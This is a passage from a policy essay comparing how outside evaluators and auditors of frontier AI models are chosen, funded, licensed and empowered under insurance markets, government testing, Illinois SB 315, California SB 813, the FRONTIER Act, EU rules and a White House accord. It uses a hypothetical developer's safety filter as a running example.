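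None of these would cover losses on the scale of COVID-19, which Weil puts at $16 trillion for the United States alone.

For now, insurers are moving away from AI. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Specialised AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million, and OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover in total. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount to settle a single lawsuit. Insurers also worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, which would prevent them from spreading the risk across unrelated customers as they usually do.

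Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, by charging more when they were unsure. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Underwriting Superintelligence*, whose host has invested in their AI insurance company, the company's founders said that simulated attacks can stand in for missing accident data. But that works only if the simulated attacks are good. CSIS says the biggest obstacle is that insurers can't see how their customers use and control AI, and wants governments to license independent verifiers to tell them. Insurance would then depend on evaluators whose work readers can already trust, and somebody would have to choose and pay them.

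### The government runs the tests

A government tester doesn't need Larkfield's business. The question is which work officials should do themselves, since they can't do everything.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for an answer in nine existing auditing systems, mostly American, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and radio devices. They found that public bodies did more of the work themselves where risks to outsiders were severe or uncertain, where claims were expensive to check, and where the evidence was sensitive. From this they derived three steps:

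1. Ask how critical the audit is by those measures. If it is critical, use a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. If it isn't, ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently.
3. Match each task to the kind of auditor that fits.

For frontier AI, they would directly involve public bodies in critical-risk tests that require access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could audit a developer's management and security and run standard benchmarks. So Larkfield could hire a firm to check its record-keeping, but officials would help test whether its model could assist someone making a biological weapon.

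The logic is sensible, but as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, their case studies show how governments divide the work, not whether the division is effective. Aviation is one of their main examples of close public involvement, yet the FAA left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this work. They reached this rough figure by adjusting the staffing of other regulators to the size of the AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. The comparison with medical devices gave 100 to 200 people, while the one with nuclear cybersecurity gave 1,250 to 2,000. If 300 staff cost $300,000 each, including equipment and overheads, the total would be $90 million a year. Britain gave the team that became UK AISI an initial £100 million in 2023, while Congress provided up to $10 million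 for its American counterpart in fiscal year 2024. Stein and colleagues would combine public money with industry fees, so a levy could pay for government testing as well as private evaluators.

A government evaluator may find it harder to hire staff than to raise money. American civil servants on the ordinary pay scale can't earn much more than $200,000 a year, and UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Developers often pay researchers several times as much. Some people will accept less to do interesting work that serves the public, and, as Stein and colleagues suggest, a government can hire outside experts on short contracts when it needs them. A separate pay scale would help more, but legislators tend to dislike paying testers more than ministers.

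*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece favouring licensed private verifiers, objects to relying on the American centre because the necessary tests don't exist yet. Private verifiers don't have those tests either, so the argument works only if several competing firms would invent them faster than one agency. They might, but the government could also pay for that competition without letting developers choose their evaluators. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) includes grants to outside organisations among four ways of developing tests, alongside work by governments, their contractors and the AI companies themselves.

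Political pressure is a more serious objection. Staff at the American centre have been reporting informally to a White House office. A president who wanted to help or punish an AI company could replace the director or cut the budget. A fixed levy would make the budget harder to cut, and a fixed term would make the director somewhat harder to replace. Neither would stop a determined government, and courts in some countries might not enforce these protections.

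It may help to split the work. Stein and colleagues divide every audit into designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Officials could design the attacks on Larkfield's filter and assign a private firm to carry them out and report the results. The agency would then decide whether a filter that fails after six hours is good enough. A politician could still press the agency to approve the filter, but the firm's finding would already be on record, and the agency would have to explain why six hours was enough.

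## What current laws and pledges require

American law leaves the choice of evaluator to the developer, and only one law, Illinois's SB 315, requires developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Two earlier laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not require an audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

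The table compares these laws with California's newer SB 813, the European Union's rules, the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026 that proposes two separate checks. None of them requires rotation.

| Rule | Is an outside check compulsory? | What does it cover? | Who chooses and pays? | Who approves the evaluator? | Who gets the full report? | Who can stop a release? |
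|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | Developer | Nobody | Developer and auditor; the state gets a redacted copy | Nobody |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | No | Not applicable | Developer, if it uses one | Nobody | No rule | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | No | Controls needed to comply with state law | Client | State agency | No rule | Nobody |
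| FRONTIER Act: audit | Yes, yearly | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Developer | Nobody | Developer, auditor and Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act: assessment | Yes, for the largest developers | Whether safeguards are adequate | Developer, under rules still to be written | Commerce Department | Developer, evaluator and federal officials | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
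| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Only under the voluntary Code, with exceptions | The model | Developer | Nobody | Developer and evaluator; the EU's AI Office gets available reports | European Commission |
| White House accord | Promised, not compulsory | Whether the company's controls work | Developer | Nobody | Company, including a board committee | Nobody |

### Compliance with what?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires an audit of the developer's compliance. DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, which a hospital could easily misread to mean that someone will test the model.

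A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous abilities and guards against them. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. If Larkfield promises in its framework that a filter will hold against "determined" attackers, the auditor would check that Larkfield tested the filter, reviewed the results before release and put a senior person in charge. The auditor wouldn't have to attack the filter or decide whether six hours of effort makes an attacker "determined".

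A compliance audit can still catch serious failures. For eleven months Anthropic's filters weren't running on many of its conversations with contractors, and an auditor who compared the company's promises with its logs might have noticed. But because Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, Larkfield also has a reason to promise less and to keep its framework vague, since a vague framework is hard to break. The law partly guards against this by making developers publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. That would expose a developer that weakened a clear promise, but it doesn't address promises that were vague from the start.

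California and New York require less. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that all three states use the same core template. That template requires a large developer to publish a framework and disclose how far it involved outside evaluators in assessing a new model, but the developer could comply by disclosing that it involved none.

#### A test of benefits against risks

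Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois's for any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards were adequate, so Larkfield's filter couldn't pass merely because Larkfield had followed a vague policy.

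The bill defines "adequate" by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. The principle is reasonable, but nobody has the numbers needed to apply it. Suppose Larkfield's model brings $1 billion of benefits a year. If it has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion catastrophe, the expected annual loss is $500 million and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $2.5 billion and it fails. An honest IVO might be unable to tell which probability is right, and one that wanted to keep Larkfield as a client could choose the lower.

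#### The EU's exceptions

The EU comes closest to requiring outside tests of the model itself. Its AI Act makes developers evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", but lets them do the work in-house. A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds a commitment to use qualified independent evaluators. There are two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is similarly safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
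- The developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models depends, at least at first, on the developer's own comparison. A developer that wrongly believed its new model resembled the old one would skip the outside evaluation that might have caught the mistake. The exception for failed searches could apply often because there are few specialised evaluators, and a developer could make a search more likely to fail by offering poor terms or too little time.

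Without these two exceptions, however, a shortage of evaluators could hold up every release, as the shortage of certifiers held up medical devices. A developer that uses no outside evaluator also has to justify this to the EU's AI Office, so officials can at least object if it didn't search hard enough for one.

#### Which models count

The American laws and the FRONTIER Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵, a tenth as much. A fixed threshold covers less over time if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. If training became five times as efficient, a model that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations would need 6 × 10²⁵ and fall outside the American rules, though it would be just as dangerous.

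The FRONTIER Act requires an official to review the threshold at least every two years, taking such advances into account, but the official can only raise it. This protects smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. It also means Congress would have to pass another law to bring a dangerous but efficiently trained model back under the rules.

### Who may do the work

Under SB 315's two main rules about money, the developer and the auditor can't hold financial interests in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on what it finds. Larkfield could obey both rules and still replace a strict auditor the following year.

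The Senate's version doesn't define "financial interest", but owning shares would surely count. If Anthropic still has its stake in the evaluation company Goodfire, it probably couldn't hire Goodfire for an Illinois audit, although OpenAI could. It is less clear whether Accenture's heavy use of Claude Code gives it a financial interest in Anthropic. The law allows individual members of the audit team to have conflicts of interest but requires the conflicts to be disclosed.

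Illinois also requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. This is an improvement on the White House accord, which Desai complained has no such rule. But no official approves an auditor beforehand. Larkfield decides whether a firm qualifies, and the attorney general would have to challenge that choice afterwards.

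#### California's list of auditors

California will approve auditors but won't require developers to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The final text of SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs) and how to suspend bad ones (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework.

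An IVO has to show that it has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and operates independently of the client. It also has to submit its proposed tests and methods. Once designated, it reports every year on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding. These reports would help a hospital compare evaluators, but the law doesn't require the accuracy measurements that would help most, such as the share of planted flaws an evaluator finds.

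An independent verification organization (IVO) may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates". That should stop a developer from hiding a bribe in an inflated fee, but it may not stop a developer from paying too little, because the market rate can itself be too low. In Gujarat, the going price of a pollution audit was well below the cost of taking the samples.

AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says the law also bars anyone who isn't registered from offering or conducting an AI audit. The coalition advised California's legislators on the bills. Omidyar Network (2026), which funds and invests in technology projects, supported both bills as complementary measures. This ban is stronger than SB 813's voluntary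 designation, but registration doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has measured an auditor's accuracy.

The California and Illinois laws could work well together. Larkfield could satisfy Illinois by hiring an IVO that California had vetted, and Illinois could later require such vetting. But California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and its registry is due a year later, so the first Illinois auditors may start work before California has approved anyone.

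California's SB 813 gives developers only a modest reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This limited benefit makes a certificate less attractive, but it also gives developers less reason to look for a lenient independent verification organisation (IVO). Connecticut's pilot also uses an advantage in court to attract developers.

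Other states have done less. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027 if the study goes well. A Massachusetts Senate provision remains pending until 5 January 2027.

#### A federal licence, and immunity from lawsuits

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license IVOs that it found to be independent of the AI industry and to have adequate plans for assessing models. Developers would still choose among the licensed IVOs. The department would have 180 days to write detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding, which would determine whether an IVO that gets most of its income from developers could count as independent.

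Under the bill, the department must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that finds the hole in Larkfield's filter can therefore protect its licence by reporting the hole and recommending an adequate fix. In the inequality for a false pass, this rule raises the penalty for lying without punishing honesty, but its strength still depends on how likely someone is to discover the lie.

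Another part of the bill works against this by making licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury, and a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it resulted from the IVO's wilful misconduct rather than carelessness.

There is a practical case for immunity. A small evaluator could never pay for a catastrophe, and fear of ruin might drive good firms out of a field that has very few. The lawsuits over PIP's breast implants also took so long that the prospect of one may not deter a certifier much. But if Congress removes the threat of lawsuits, more depends on the officials who inspect evaluators' work. The bill does give them a useful backcheck, since they could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Unlike in Gujarat, however,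 the bill doesn't fix how many assessments they must repeat or require them to choose at random.

### What the auditor sees, and what everyone else sees

The Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. An auditor who can't take notes will have trouble comparing hundreds of documents or defending a conclusion a year later. The Senate's version also grants access to materials without mentioning staff. The FRONTIER Act covers staff and systems as well. Access to staff matters because some of what an auditor needs to know may never have been written down.

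The federal bill would also require a developer's security restrictions on IVO assessments to be reasonable and narrowly tailored. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access, so readers would know if Larkfield had denied it access to uploaded files.

After an Illinois audit, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It makes the redactions itself, to protect such things as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify them. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The Senate's version gives them no explicit right to the full report, but it exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests. The drafters evidently expected the state to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation.

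This is a serious weakness because officials cannot easily check whether a redaction protects a secret or hides something embarrassing. METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how much can be redacted for commercial reasons. METR was at least free to tell readers whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. An Illinois auditor would need to negotiate that right, because the law leaves it to the developer to describe the redactions.

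The FRONTIER Act handles this better:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended fixes.
3. The IVO gives an opinion within another seven days on whether those actions are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a summary of the findings, including that opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.
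5. Federal officials can demand the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. They can also ask the department to review a redaction they consider too broad.

Because the report goes to both at once, Larkfield can't press the IVO to soften the final version after seeing it. It could still argue over a draft, unless the department's rules prevented that. The IVO must also send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that a favourable finding no longer holds, for instance if a model has developed new abilities. This would give Larkfield's customers less protection than it gives officials, because the bill's publication rule covers the regular reports but doesn't mention the supplemental ones.

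### Fines and emergency orders

In Illinois, a developer can't operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contact details. A failed audit doesn't stop a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If Larkfield has revenue of $2 billion a year, the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than five hours of revenue.

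The fee pays for administering the law. New York likewise charges large developers for the cost of overseeing them. Both states thus accept the principle behind a pooled fund, that developers should share the cost of public oversight, but neither uses the money to pay evaluators.

The FRONTIER Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a developer that denied its IVO access for a year could owe up to $365 million. That sum would matter even to a very large developer, although the attorney general would have to ask a court to impose it.

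The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. This would finally connect an evaluator's finding to an official who can act on it. But the bill defines an imminent risk only as a "present or impending" one, so lawyers could argue for months over whether a filter that fails in six hours qualifies. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a particular company might also exploit this vagueness, although a final order would need a written factual basis.

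The IVO provisions do not require a developer to wait for a favourable report before releasing a model. Because reports are due only every six months, Larkfield could release two or three models between them. Officials could order an extra assessment after a substantial change to a model, but they would have to act quickly.

In the EU, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can then require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are the strongest powers now in force over frontier models, and the only ones in this section that let an authority choose the evaluator. They don't include approval before release, and a recall would do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

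President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A full 30 days would be generous by current standards, since UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but "up to" 30 days could also mean as few as two.

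### The accord's December deadlines

Duball describes the White House accord as a form of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The two-page text sets out four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee. The internal team and the outside auditor both report to the committee, according to Mascellino. The auditor's findings would therefore reach directors who don't run the company day to day, but the accord doesn't promise to share those findings with the government or the public.

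Reporting to the board has some value, because a manager who wanted to release Larkfield's model on time would find it harder to suppress an unfavorable report that the directors had also received. But directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and the people who would be harmed if the filter failed have no seat on the committee.

On 3 December the White House and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce how it will put the controls in place. The promise about board review is softer than the promise to hire an auditor: each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post.

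The Jerusalem Post's account of the meeting doesn't name an auditor for any of the six companies. Anthropic already has Accenture and METR working inside the company, and OpenAI has announced Goodfire, but that doesn't mean any of them will be the accord's auditor. A firm that only checks paperwork would satisfy the accord's wording as well as a team that attacks the models, so each company's choice will show how seriously it takes the pledge.

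Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A company that broke such a public promise might face a claim that it had deceived its customers. For now, though, Larkfield could sign, hire the most lenient auditor available and ignore the auditor's report without breaking the accord's terms, provided its board committee didn't object.

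### Evaluators inside the company

None of these rules requires a developer to host embedded evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would come closest, since its IVOs would carry out "ongoing assessment" and could request access to records, systems and staff at any time. That would make some of what METR negotiated with Anthropic a legal right.

The evaluators' open letter of September 2026 is stricter about an embedded evaluator's other business with the developer than any of the laws are. SB 813 requires only that financial relationships not affect an IVO's judgement, which an evaluator can sincerely claim of almost any relationship. Illinois's ban on financial interests might not cover ordinary business. A legislature could fix this by setting a dollar limit, for example by barring an auditor that had sold the developer more than $100,000 of other services in the past two years.

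The companies' stated positions differ more than their current practice does. OpenAI has proposed letting developers hire their own auditors without a government licence, which is close to what Illinois enacted. Anthropic has said that pooled or government money would be better than paying an evaluator directly. None of the American texts creates such a fund, so Anthropic can comply with all of them while still paying evaluators directly, which it considers less desirable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, doesn't endorse either position in its guidance.

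Critics disagree about what current laws and pledges lack. Desai wants rules on who is qualified to evaluate models. Fathom wants government licensing and mandatory checks for catastrophic risks. Campaigners against superintelligence would put the burden of proof on developers, which no rule in the table does. Even the FRONTIER Act lets a model stay on the market until an official finds an imminent danger.

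Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, may show whether Kalkar and colleagues are right to worry about what embedding will make normal. By then, the firms that know Larkfield best will be those it has already let inside, and hiring one of them would save months of learning. But a firm that spent 2027 testing Larkfield's safeguards and suggesting improvements would have to judge whether Larkfield had managed its risks properly, and the firm might be partly responsible for any failure it found. SB 315 would require the auditor to disclose this conflict but would not forbid Larkfield to hire it.
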